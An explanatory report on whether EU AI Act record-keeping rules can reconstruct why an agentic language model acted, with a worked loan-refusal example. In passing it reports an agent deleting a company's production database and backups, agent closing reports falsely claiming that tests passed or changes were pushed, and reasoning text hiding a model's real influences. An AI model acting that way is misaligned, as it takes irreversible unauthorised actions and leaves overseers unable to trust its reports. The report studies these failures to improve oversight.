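# Whether AI record-keeping mandates can reconstruct why an agentic language model acted

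## How an agent acts and what records it leaves

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can take actions as well as write text, such as searching the web, querying a database, editing a file or refusing a loan application. The European Union's AI Act and similar laws require some AI systems to keep logs so that people can trace what the systems did. Establishing why an agent acted is harder, and whether logs can do so depends first on what records the agent leaves and who or what wrote each part of them.

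### One pass of the loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To open a file or look up a credit record, it needs the software around it, which engineers call the harness or sometimes the scaffold. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents use the same basic loop.

The harness begins each pass by assembling the context, which is all the text the model will receive. In Codex, the context contains standing instructions, a list of available tools with the format for requesting each one, a note on permissions and the agent's working folder, and the user's request. The harness sends the context to a server where the model runs, and the model generates output in small units of text called tokens. The output is either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names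 a tool and supplies its arguments (for example, the shell tool and a command to print a particular file). Reasoning text may come before either.

The harness reads the model's request, executes it, and adds the call and its result to the context. It then sends the longer context back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents and found a median of 59 actions per session.

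Codex sends the whole history again on every pass because the server does not rely on any memory of the last one. Everything that reaches the model from outside, whether an instruction, a web page or a line on a form, reaches it as part of the context. For tracing, this means that a complete copy of the context for a given pass would contain every external influence on the next action, a kind of record that does not exist for a human loan officer.

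The people who operate an agent often lack a complete record, for several reasons found in Bolin's account. The server can add a system message whose content the harness does not control. The model's reasoning comes back as a short summary and an encrypted block, which the harness can return to the server but cannot read. Every model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, so long runs have to drop material. Past a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, part of which is also encrypted. The model then works from that list, so someone who later reads the full history will be reading passages the model no longer had.

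### The records and their authors

The fullest record of a run is the transcript, which contains the instructions, inputs, model output, tool calls and results in order. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls it a "trace" or "trajectory". The operator writes the instructions, the user writes the request, the model generates its own output, and the tool results may come from anywhere, including strangers' websites. The harness usually assembles these into the transcript.

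Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* is a common file format for transcripts. An entry for an agent's step can hold the step's number and time, the model's name, its message, its reasoning, the tool call with its arguments, and an "observation", meaning whatever the tool returned. For some agents, Harbor's software builds this file after the run by converting the agent's own event files, so an investigator may be reading a converted version of the original record.

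The tool log is a narrower record, in which the harness stores each tool call with its arguments, result and time. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that the harness records these calls as they happen and that the agent does not compose the log. This makes the log the best evidence of what an agent did, but the model still generates the arguments, which the harness only copies. If an agent emails a customer that a refund is on its way, the log is good evidence that the email was sent, but not that the refund is coming.

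A tool log can also be incomplete. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format for agent sessions and describes three ways to attach a recorder. The recorder can subscribe to events the harness emits, read the transcript the harness keeps, or act as a proxy for model and tool calls. Each method captures only the calls that reach it. A session that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, so a missing entry does not show that nothing happened.

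The amount of detail in each entry is a choice, and the default is usually to record little. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still in development, recommends logging a tool's name and an identifier for the call, but makes the arguments and the result opt-in. By default, software that follows the conventions should not record the model's instructions, inputs or outputs. The stated reasons are that this content is sensitive and often large, and that storing it may be costly or raise regulatory problems.

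The chain of thought is reasoning text that the model alone writes before an answer or an action. Of all the records, it seems to explain most directly why the agent acted, but it can omit what influenced the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model's loan decision changed with the quality of the applicant's English, and in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026), a test model followed a hidden rule. In both cases, the written reasoning cited the applicant's finances. The text is also often missing or short. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that these were summaries rather than the reasoning itself.

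The model also writes the self-report, which is the agent's account of what it did, written afterward. It may be a routine closing message or an answer to a question. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a case of the second kind. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single call to the company's cloud provider. (The provider later restored the data.) When the founder asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had not understood the command before running it. The model generated this reply in another pass of the loop, after the harness added the founder's question to the context. People read the reply as a confession, but the statement about guessing is a later claim about the run that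 may or may not be correct, while the call to the cloud provider is a fact about the run.

Routine self-reports leave out most of what happened. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the closing report mentioned an average of 9.4% of the actions in the tool log. Some omission is unavoidable, since reports with a median of four claims cannot cover 59 actions. Some reports were also wrong. One stated that all tests had passed when the log contained no test run, and another said the agent had sent changes to a shared code repository when it had not. It is unclear how common such errors are. The researchers used a second language model to check claims against the logs, but it agreed poorly with their own hand coding, so they drew no conclusions from its error rate. All their sessions also came from coding work. For agents in other jobs, the safest habit is to separate the transcript from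 the outcome, as Anthropic recommends for testing. A travel-booking agent's transcript may end by stating that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

The last item is the configuration, which covers the model and its version, the harness and the settings. People choose most of these, and the harness and the model's server report them. The model an operator requests can differ from the one that responds. In Kainan and Hershman's example, a request for a model by its general name leads to a particular dated version, so their format has a field for each. However, it makes the harness's name and version mandatory and leaves the model's optional. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the same pair of model fields and adds the sampling settings. These include the temperature, which controls how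 much chance enters into the choice of each token, and the seed, a number that makes a repeated request more likely to give the same result. Without these details, nobody can be confident of setting up the same agent again to test it.

### An invented loan refusal

*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that European banks' uses of AI, including credit scoring, increased strongly between 2023 and 2024. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms that arrange mortgages have begun to use language-model agents alongside their loan officers. The AI Act will require automatic logs for some uses of AI, including credit scoring. Kainan and Hershman give December 2027 as the start date for this requirement.

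The following case is invented, as are the bank, the applicant and all the figures. It also goes a little further than the practice Toles and colleagues describe, in that the agent decides alone. A bank's agent handles an application for a consumer loan and refuses it, in seven steps:

1. It loads its instructions and the bank's credit policy.
2. It reads the application form, which includes the applicant's postcode.
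3. It fetches the applicant's credit file, which contains one missed card payment from the previous year.
4. It searches the web for the applicant's employer and reads a page about layoffs there.
5. It calculates that debt payments would take up 31% of the applicant's income. The policy's limit is 40%, so the applicant passes.
6. It writes reasoning that cites unstable income.
7. It submits the refusal.

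Suppose the bank keeps the full arguments and results of each tool call, the complete reasoning, and the versions and settings of the model and harness. Its record of the last four steps would look roughly like this.

| Step | Time | Content of the record | Who or what wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10:42:07 | Web search for the employer's name; text of a news page about layoffs | The model wrote the query, a news site wrote the page, and the harness logged both |
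| 5 | 10:42:15 | Calculator call: payments of €930 a month, income of €3,000 a month; result 31% | The model supplied the figures, the calculator returned the result, and the harness logged both |
| 6 | 10:42:21 | "Debt ratio is within the 40% limit. Income appears unstable. Refuse." | The model |
| 7 | 10:42:22 | Call to the bank's decision system: refuse; result: confirmation number | The model wrote the call, the decision system returned the number, and the harness logged both |

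Steps 6 and 7 come from a single pass of the loop, in which the model generated the reasoning and then the tool call. If the bank had kept only the data that OpenTelemetry's conventions include by default, the row for step 4 would contain the name of a search tool and a call identifier, with no mention of layoffs, and the row for step 6 would be empty. If an employee asked the agent the next day why it had refused the loan, its answer would be a self-report and would add an eighth row.

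The agent's refusal has three possible causes. The layoffs page is the most obvious, since it bears directly on whether the applicant will keep earning. But neither that page nor any other source for the remark about income appears in the reasoning at step 6.

The postcode is another possible influence on the loan decision. It can act as a proxy for wealth or ethnicity, and language models do respond to such details in financial documents. When Toles and colleagues asked seven models which deposits in a bank statement might have come from abroad, the models flagged 74.0% of deposits from senders with non-English names and 15.7% of deposits from senders with English names. The study tested names rather than postcodes, and the task was not a loan decision, but the result is reason enough to keep considering the postcode as a possible influence.

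The credit file also shows one missed payment, which is minor and which the policy may well allow. A model could still have given it weight and loosely summarized the result as instability.

The harness sent the earlier history with each new request, so the form, the credit file and the news page were all in the context when the model generated step 6. The postcode was there too, although no entry after step 2 refers to it. These three sources may also have produced the refusal together, with none of them enough to do so alone.

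## What it means to ask why an agent acted

If the applicant asks why the bank's agent refused the loan, that could mean several questions, each needing different evidence. The bank could list the seven steps the agent took or cite its credit policy, but neither answer would show whether the postcode made a difference to the application or which factors led the model to refuse it.

### Four questions about one refusal

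Four of these questions matter for record-keeping:

- Sequence: which steps led to the action?
- Authority: which instruction or permission did the agent act under?
- Cause: which factors, if changed, would have changed the action?
- Reason: which consideration did the model actually act on?

The bank's record settles the sequence, because it lists all seven steps in order, provided that every call passed through the recorder.

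The record also contains most of the evidence about whether the agent was authorised to refuse the applicant, because the agent loaded the credit policy at the first step. The applicant passes the debt limit, so that limit doesn't justify the refusal. If another clause lets the agent refuse applicants with unstable income, that clause covers the refusal. If no clause does, the agent had access to the decision system but no rule that supported this use of it. Access is weak evidence of permission. A coding agent was technically able to make the call that deleted PocketOS's database, but that doesn't show that anyone had authorised it. Even if a clause allowed the refusal, the model may have refused for some other reason.

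The usual test for a cause is counterfactual. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) describes it as supposing that X did not occur and looking for the effect on Y. In the loan case, the question is whether the agent would still have refused if it had never found the layoffs page. The record cannot show this, because it covers only the run in which the agent found the page.

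Several factors can also combine to produce a decision. Suppose the model refused only because the layoffs page, the postcode and the missed payment were all present. Removing any one of them would reverse the decision, so all three count as causes. If any one of them was enough, removing the postcode alone would change nothing, and an investigator who tested only that would wrongly conclude that the postcode played no part. Three factors that can each be present or absent give eight combinations, and the bank's record contains only one. The model's decision can also depend on chance. If it would refuse nine times in ten with the layoffs page and three times in ten without it, the page made the refusal much more likely but did not guarantee it.

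Some factors are hard to change on their own. An investigator can easily replace one postcode with another, but the worry may be that the postcode stands in for ethnicity. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) points out that people often define social categories such as race partly through other features, so nobody can cleanly change the category while holding everything else fixed. Changing the postcode therefore measures only the effect of the postcode, and a claim about the effect of ethnicity needs a separate argument.

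Even a complete record of the sequence of events does not establish why the model acted. The model could have left exactly the same record, including the sentence "Income appears unstable," whether it acted on the layoffs, the postcode or the missed payment.

### Having a reason and acting for it

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 essay that opens *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), the philosopher Donald Davidson distinguished having a reason for an action from acting because of that reason. On his account, a person's reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude toward actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Someone who wants to lose weight and believes that exercise will help has a reason to exercise, but may exercise for a different reason, such as to meet a friend at the gym. Davidson argued that a person acts because of a reason only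 if that reason caused the action.

The bank's agent had counterparts to both parts of such a reason. Its instructions were to apply the bank's lending standards, and a page in its context reported layoffs at the applicant's employer. The record establishes that the agent had both and that it refused the loan, but not that it refused because of them.

Not every cause is a reason. If a stray character on the form had tipped the model toward refusal, the character would be a cause but not a consideration against lending. For Davidson, a reason must show something that favoured the action from the agent's point of view. He also warned that adding causation does not complete the definition of acting for a reason. Suppose, in the loan case, that alarming text of any kind makes the model more cautious. The layoffs page would then have caused the refusal and supplied a good reason for it, but the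 model would not have refused for that reason.

Many of Davidson's contemporaries denied that reasons could be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with making the causal view dominant. The view still has critics, and *Reasons for Action* (2011) argues that Davidson's answer created confusion about the agent's own reasons and offers a different account. The dispute is about how to analyse the word "because", and both sides can accept that a person may have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason.

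Davidson thought people could be wrong about their own reasons. In one of his examples, someone who poisons Charles wants both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive led to the act.

### Whether a language model can have reasons

All of this assumes that a language model can act for a reason, which some researchers doubt. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AI researcher Murray Shanahan has warned against applying words such as "believes" and "intends" to AI systems. One reason for doubt is that nobody knows which drives, if any, a language model has. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts this with animals, whose behaviour people can usually explain by feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating. It adds that a conversational model does little except produce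 text, so when it contradicts itself there is no obvious way to tell which statement represents its belief. Another doubt, discussed in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), is whether a system whose only inputs are strings of text can understand anything about the external world. On the sceptical view, the fourth question has no answer in the loan case, because there is nothing to find beyond the output the model computed and the inputs that affected it.

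The opposing view is that a functional sense of "reason" is enough. In this sense, a belief or desire is whatever plays the right part in producing behaviour, regardless of what the system is made of or whether it has experiences. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives a statistical version. A "belief" is a part of the model's internal state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed, and a "desire" is a part that is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the agent does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of philosophical accounts imply that language agents can have beliefs and desires. It makes an exception for the view that the science of human cognition defines these states, since a language model works very differently inside.

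Ward and colleagues define intention in a way that an investigator can test by observing behaviour. An agent intends an outcome if it would find some other action just as good when that action is guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

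They extend the definition to cases where no single reason is enough. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, but would keep her money if she stood to gain only one of these. The extended definition looks for the smallest set of outcomes that would make another action just as good if it also produced them. That set includes all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

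Applied to the loan, the test is whether the agent would be equally ready to approve if repayment were certain. If it would, it refused in order to avoid a default. If it would still refuse, it had another aim or was making a mistake. The possibility of a mistake is a weakness of the test. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural definition matches one based on the agent's own beliefs and goals only if the agent reliably chooses the best action as circumstances change, and language models often do not.

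The functional sense is enough for record-keeping. A bank or regulator needs to know which consideration governed the refusal to correct the decision and predict the next one, and neither task depends on whether the model has experiences. Agents also avoid part of the difficulty that conversational models pose, because submitting a refusal changes something in the bank's system, and an investigator can compare that act with what the model wrote.

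### The double-standard objection

A different objection accepts that models have reasons in some sense but holds that it is unfair to demand proof of them. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in two premises and a conclusion. With the supporting claims written out, it runs as follows:

1. People often do not know what led to their decisions, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations.
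2. An AI system can give reasons of the same kind, so it is at least as transparent as a person.
3. Society accepts this degree of transparency from people who make important decisions.
4. What is good enough for people is good enough for AI systems.
5. The demand that AI systems be more transparent is therefore mistaken.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the classic evidence for the first premise. In one study, interviewers asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no.

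Another experiment, which Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses. Participants read a file about a job applicant and rated her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, to measure how much each one affected the ratings. For intelligence, the correlation between participants' accounts of what had influenced them and the measured effects was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. It was −0.31 for how much they liked her and close to zero for her sympathy and flexibility. People who had never seen the file, and only guessed how such details would affect them, were about as accurate as the participants on each quality.

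Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgments by applying common ideas about what influences such judgments. They proposed that an explanation shows real awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. They acknowledged that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies did not show that people can never explain their judgments accurately.

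Later research is more favourable to human self-knowledge. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports experiments in which people chose between options with several features and then rated how much weight they had given each one. The average correlation between these ratings and the weights estimated from their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested whether people knew what caused their decision process, not whether they knew the process itself. A shopper who says she chose a pair because it seemed softer may be right about her reason, even if she is wrong about the cause because the pair's position made it seem softer. The first premise is therefore true of many decisions, but the evidence supports it better for causes than for reasons.

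In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) make the fullest case that there is a double standard, with AI expected to be more transparent than people. When a judge or an official explains a decision, they observe, the explanation refers to beliefs, goals and the weight of different factors. Nobody asks for a description of the person's brain processes, which would not help anyone contest the decision. They conclude that AI systems should give explanations at the same level, and that the required degree of transparency should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides. They allow that a stricter standard would probably be justified for AI that became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

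One reply is that institutions test the reasons people give. A manager can ask a loan officer why another applicant with the same employer got a loan last week. The officer remembers both cases, has to reconcile them, and may lose the job for lying. The officer who has cited unstable income once is also under pressure to apply the same rule next time, so the stated reason is a better guide to later decisions. An agent can answer the manager's question too, but it has no job to lose, and its next run will not follow the rule it cited unless someone adds that rule to its context. Zerilli and colleagues respond to a similar point by arguing that sanctions exist to correct human motives, which machines lack. But questioning and sanctions also help show whether a stated reason is genuine, and a model's explanation lacks that check.

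Hill argues that what is good enough for people is not necessarily good enough for AI. He says the hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable and similar from person to person, while those of AI systems vary with their data and goals and change quickly. These systems could discriminate in ways that nobody has learned to look for. When a bank replaces its model with a new version, the new model may in effect be a different kind of decision-maker.

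With the right records and access to the same model, a bank can approximately recreate the situation in which its agent decided on a loan, change the applicant's postcode, and see what happens. It can't put a loan officer back in the same situation with no memory of the case. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) likewise argues that algorithms make it possible to scrutinise choices in their design, and that ambiguity returns when people override the results. It is reasonable to ask more of an agent than of a loan officer because more evidence is available.

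The objection does show that it is unreasonable to require a bank to explain everything that happened inside the model before anyone may rely on the decision, since no human decision-maker could meet that standard. But the bank could still reasonably be required to keep enough records to test the explanation its agent gave.

### What a faithful reconstruction must achieve

A reconstruction is an after-the-fact account of an action. It is faithful if it correctly answers the question it addresses and the evidence rules out the main alternatives. The requirements differ among the four questions.

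| Question | What the reconstruction must establish | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Every step that led to the action, in order, with its content and evidence that no step is missing | The seven steps, and confirmation that the refusal took effect |
| Authority | Which instructions and permissions were in force, who issued them, whether they reached the model, and whether they covered the action | The policy the agent loaded, and whether any clause allows refusal for unstable income |
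| Cause | Which changes, alone or together, would have changed the action or its likelihood | How often the same model refuses without the layoffs page, with another postcode, without the missed payment, and with these changes combined |
| Reason | Which consideration the model acted on, and that the action depended on what this consideration meant for the decision | Whether the model refused because it took the layoffs to threaten this applicant's income |

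A record could in principle contain the reason itself. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes "thought logging", in which a separate system would examine an AI system's computations and list its goals and beliefs over time, such as the goal of winning a chess game. The paper also discusses logging reasons and internal mechanisms, but it presents all of this as a challenge for future research. Ordinary transcripts and tool logs don't contain such entries, so an investigator has to infer the reason from other evidence.

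In the loan case, the investigator could leave the layoffs page in the context and add reliable information that the applicant has moved to a secure job elsewhere. If the model was acting on the threat to income, it should now be much less likely to refuse. If it refuses just as often, it was probably not acting on that threat, even if removing the page would have changed the result.

Nisbett and Wilson's outsider test also applies. Anyone who saw the layoffs page and the refusal would guess that the agent refused because of unstable income, so the model's statement to that effect is weak evidence that this was the reason. The explanation becomes more convincing if it predicts other decisions better than such a guess would. For example, if the explanation is right, the agent should refuse applicants with insecure incomes and approve similar applicants with secure ones, whatever their postcodes.

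## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged

Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets out what a high-risk AI system must be able to record, and Articles 19 and 26 set out who keeps the resulting logs. Lawmakers wrote these articles for AI systems of every kind, including exam-marking software and face recognition, and did not mention language models or agents in them. The bank would therefore have to work out how a few general phrases apply to the loan agent's seven-step run to know how much of it to keep.

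### Which agents the Act covers

The logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or judging whether a person is creditworthy.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page says this is the use the provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same model in the same harness can therefore be high-risk in one product and not in another. The loan agent is high-risk because its job is to assess creditworthiness. PocketOS's coding agent would not be, because general programming is not a listed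 use. Article 12 would therefore not have required any log of the call that deleted the company's database, regardless of the damage.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a system in a listed field is not always high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people by automatically evaluating things like their economic situation, as the loan agent does.

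In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats human involvement as irrelevant to classification, so the bank's agent would still be high-risk even if a loan officer approved each refusal. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that agents or modules that jointly influence a listed decision count as one system. The bank therefore could not avoid the high-risk classification by giving the web search to one agent and the calculation to another. The guidelines do not explain what a high-risk system must log. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that they cover only classification and that guidance on the compliance duties will follow.

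Many general-purpose agents fall outside the logging rules because their providers offer them for research, programming or office work. *Right to History* (2026) discusses an agent that someone runs on a personal computer, where no separate provider controls the log and the user is provider, deployer and overseer at once. The Act covers purely private use even less, because its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity.

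### The text of Article 12

The first of the article's three paragraphs, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, provides that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. This requirement governs how the provider designs the system. A provider would have a weak case for arguing that the ability to record is enough if its software can record tool calls in full but leaves that recording off by default, as under OpenTelemetry's conventions. Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the logs the system generates, which would achieve little if the relevant recording were switched off.

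The second paragraph explains what the logs are for. They must allow "a level of traceability" of the system's functioning that is appropriate to its intended purpose, and to that end the system must be able to record events relevant for:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on the market, under Article 72;
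- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use, under Article 26(5).

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original compliance assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Replacing the loan agent's language model could be one, which is a reason to log the model's version. The risk to fundamental rights includes discrimination. A bank can detect that its agent treats some postcodes worse than others only if it can connect postcodes with outcomes, so there is a good case that the log must at least make that connection possible.

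Only the third paragraph of Article 12 lists specific contents for logs, and it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a person in a crowd by face recognition. Logs of these systems must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system checked, which input data produced a match, and which people verified the result. They do not have to show which features of a face led the system to report a match. Article 12 contains no minimum list for any other high-risk use, such as credit scoring or recruitment.

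### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs their high-risk systems generate automatically, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, gives the wording of both. The bank is both provider and deployer if it built its agent and put it into service under its own name. If it bought the agent from a software company, that company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

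The provider and the deployer each have to keep logs only to the extent that the logs are "under their control". This limit matters for agents because different companies often run different parts of them. If the model's full reasoning arrives encrypted, as it does in Codex, the bank could store it but not read it. Any readable copy would be on the servers of the company that runs the model. If that company is neither the provider nor the deployer of the loan agent, Articles 19 and 26 do not require it to keep anything.

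The retention period must be appropriate to the system's intended purpose and last at least six months. Six months may be too short for a loan agent, since an applicant might complain, or a pattern of discrimination might emerge, much later. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes a tool for finding gaps in companies' compliance, which compares a company's stated retention period with the six-month minimum. A period could pass that check and still be too short for the system's purpose. Other EU or national law can change the period, and both articles specifically mention data protection law, which may limit how long logs can be kept.

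Banks and other financial institutions subject to governance requirements under EU financial services law must keep the logs as part of the documentation they must already keep under that law. Complying with its governance rules also counts as fulfilling the deployer's general duty to monitor the system. Neither rule adds to what a log must contain.

### What the logs are used for

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can monitor them, interpret their output correctly, override them and stop them. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. A loan officer reviewing the refusal could see from the log that the applicant passed the debt test and that the agent had read a page about layoffs. But Article 14 covers what people can do while the system is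 in use and does not require a record of what the model took into account.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, to check that the system still complies with the Act. Logs from deployers are an obvious source. This monitoring is mostly about patterns, such as a rising share of refusals after a model update, and much of it can be done without knowing why the agent refused any particular applicant.

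Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. A serious incident can be a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory loan refusal might qualify. The duty to report arises once the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider could establish that link without knowing whether the system refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode or a missed payment.

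The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. This could be one of the Act's most useful rules for agents, because an investigator needs the same model and harness to rerun the decision. But the rule protects the system only after an incident, and a provider that rents its model may be unable to stop the owner from withdrawing it.

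### When the model comes from another company

Many companies that build agents use someone else's model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's AI and compliance teams to examine this arrangement, using the case of a recruitment system that relies on an outside model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. They explain that the company that builds the high-risk system is responsible for its compliance, even though the company may depend on the model's developer for the necessary technical information. They warn that gaps in this information can leave the company short of evidence and make oversight harder for the deployer.

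Under Article 25, if the bank uses a general-purpose agent already on the market to assess creditworthiness, the change of purpose makes the bank the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then cooperate, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, defines this cooperation to include, where relevant, adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing and validation.

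If the bank instead builds its own agent around a model it rents, Article 25(4) requires the bank and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the bank needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might provide, making clear that the rule covers language models. It also introduced fines for breaching either cooperation duty of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to most companies.

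Neither rule specifically requires a model supplier to hand over readable reasoning text or its own server logs. The supplier owes what the bank needs for compliance, so the scope of the agreement depends partly on what Article 12 requires. If Article 12 requires only a list of events, the bank may need only the model's version and the output it already receives. If the bank must be able to reconstruct each decision, it has a much stronger claim to details of any hidden system message and to continued access to the same version of the model.

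### When the duties begin

The logging rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, a date that *Right to History* still gives, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 12, 14, 19, 25 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk under Annex III, including the loan agent, and from 2 August 2028 to those classed as high-risk under Annex I.

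Sources give different dates for when the EU adopted this change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The authoritative Official Journal published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July with the date 8 July 2026, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists as the date of signature. The regulation's notes record that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June.

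The postponement does not cover Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems has been postponed, so they can have little practical effect before December 2027.

Some agents will stay outside the rules even after that. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already in service when the rules take effect is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank that launched its loan agent in November 2027 could therefore run it without the logging duties until it made such a change. Replacing the language model looks like a significant change, but the regulation does not make this clear.

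### The draft standards

Article 12 is general, so much of the detail will come from technical standards. These are voluntary, but if a system conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference appears in the Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. Two standards deal with logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the first provides the technical basis and the second connects it to the Act.

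CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1. Its public contents list follows Article 12 closely. It has headings for events that help analyse hazardous situations, that may indicate a substantial modification, or that are needed for post-market monitoring or the deployer's monitoring, followed by extra requirements for remote biometric identification. Other headings cover storage, log protection, privacy and the continual reassessment of which events to log. No heading refers to reasons or explanations. The introduction links the general requirements to "levels of traceability", which suggests that different systems may need different amounts of detail.

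The international draft is better known through *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by VDE, a German electrical engineering association. In the version VDE describes, routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention can each trigger a log entry. The information to record includes error codes and their severity, failed operations, retries, recovery steps, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft also calls for linking log entries to design decisions, data flows and governance controls so that people can audit the system's behaviour. It does not impose a fixed format.

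Much of that list suits software that breaks down, but the loan agent had no error to log. Every tool call worked, and the decision system returned a confirmation number. The item about data flows is more useful here because a bank following it might record that the layoffs page entered the context before the refusal.

Both standards were still drafts in June 2026. Smith reported then that ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final draft stage and prEN 18229-1 was at the stage where national standards bodies comment and vote. According to the European Parliament's briefing, only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared by 21 October. The rest were still in development, so companies have no finished harmonised standard on logging to follow.

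### Two readings of traceability

People who have tried to apply Article 12 disagree about how much it requires. On the narrow reading, a high-risk system needs to record relevant events and nothing more. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Article 12 requires the recording of "events", and an event is something that happens, such as a tool call or a refusal.
2. The events need only be relevant to the three purposes in the second paragraph, which concern risks, modifications and monitoring. Explaining individual decisions is not among them.
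3. Where lawmakers wanted particular contents, they listed them, and they did so only for remote biometric identification.
4. Other articles deal with understanding and explaining a system's output, so there is no need to read those aims into the logging rule.

On the purposive reading, the log must contain enough to reconstruct a decision. Its premises are these:

1. EU courts interpret a provision in light of its purpose and context as well as its wording.
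2. The stated purpose of the logs is traceability of the system's functioning, at a level appropriate to its intended purpose.
3. The functioning of a system that decides about people consists largely of turning information about them into decisions.
4. Nobody can trace that functioning, or recognise a risk such as discrimination, from a log that omits the information behind a decision.

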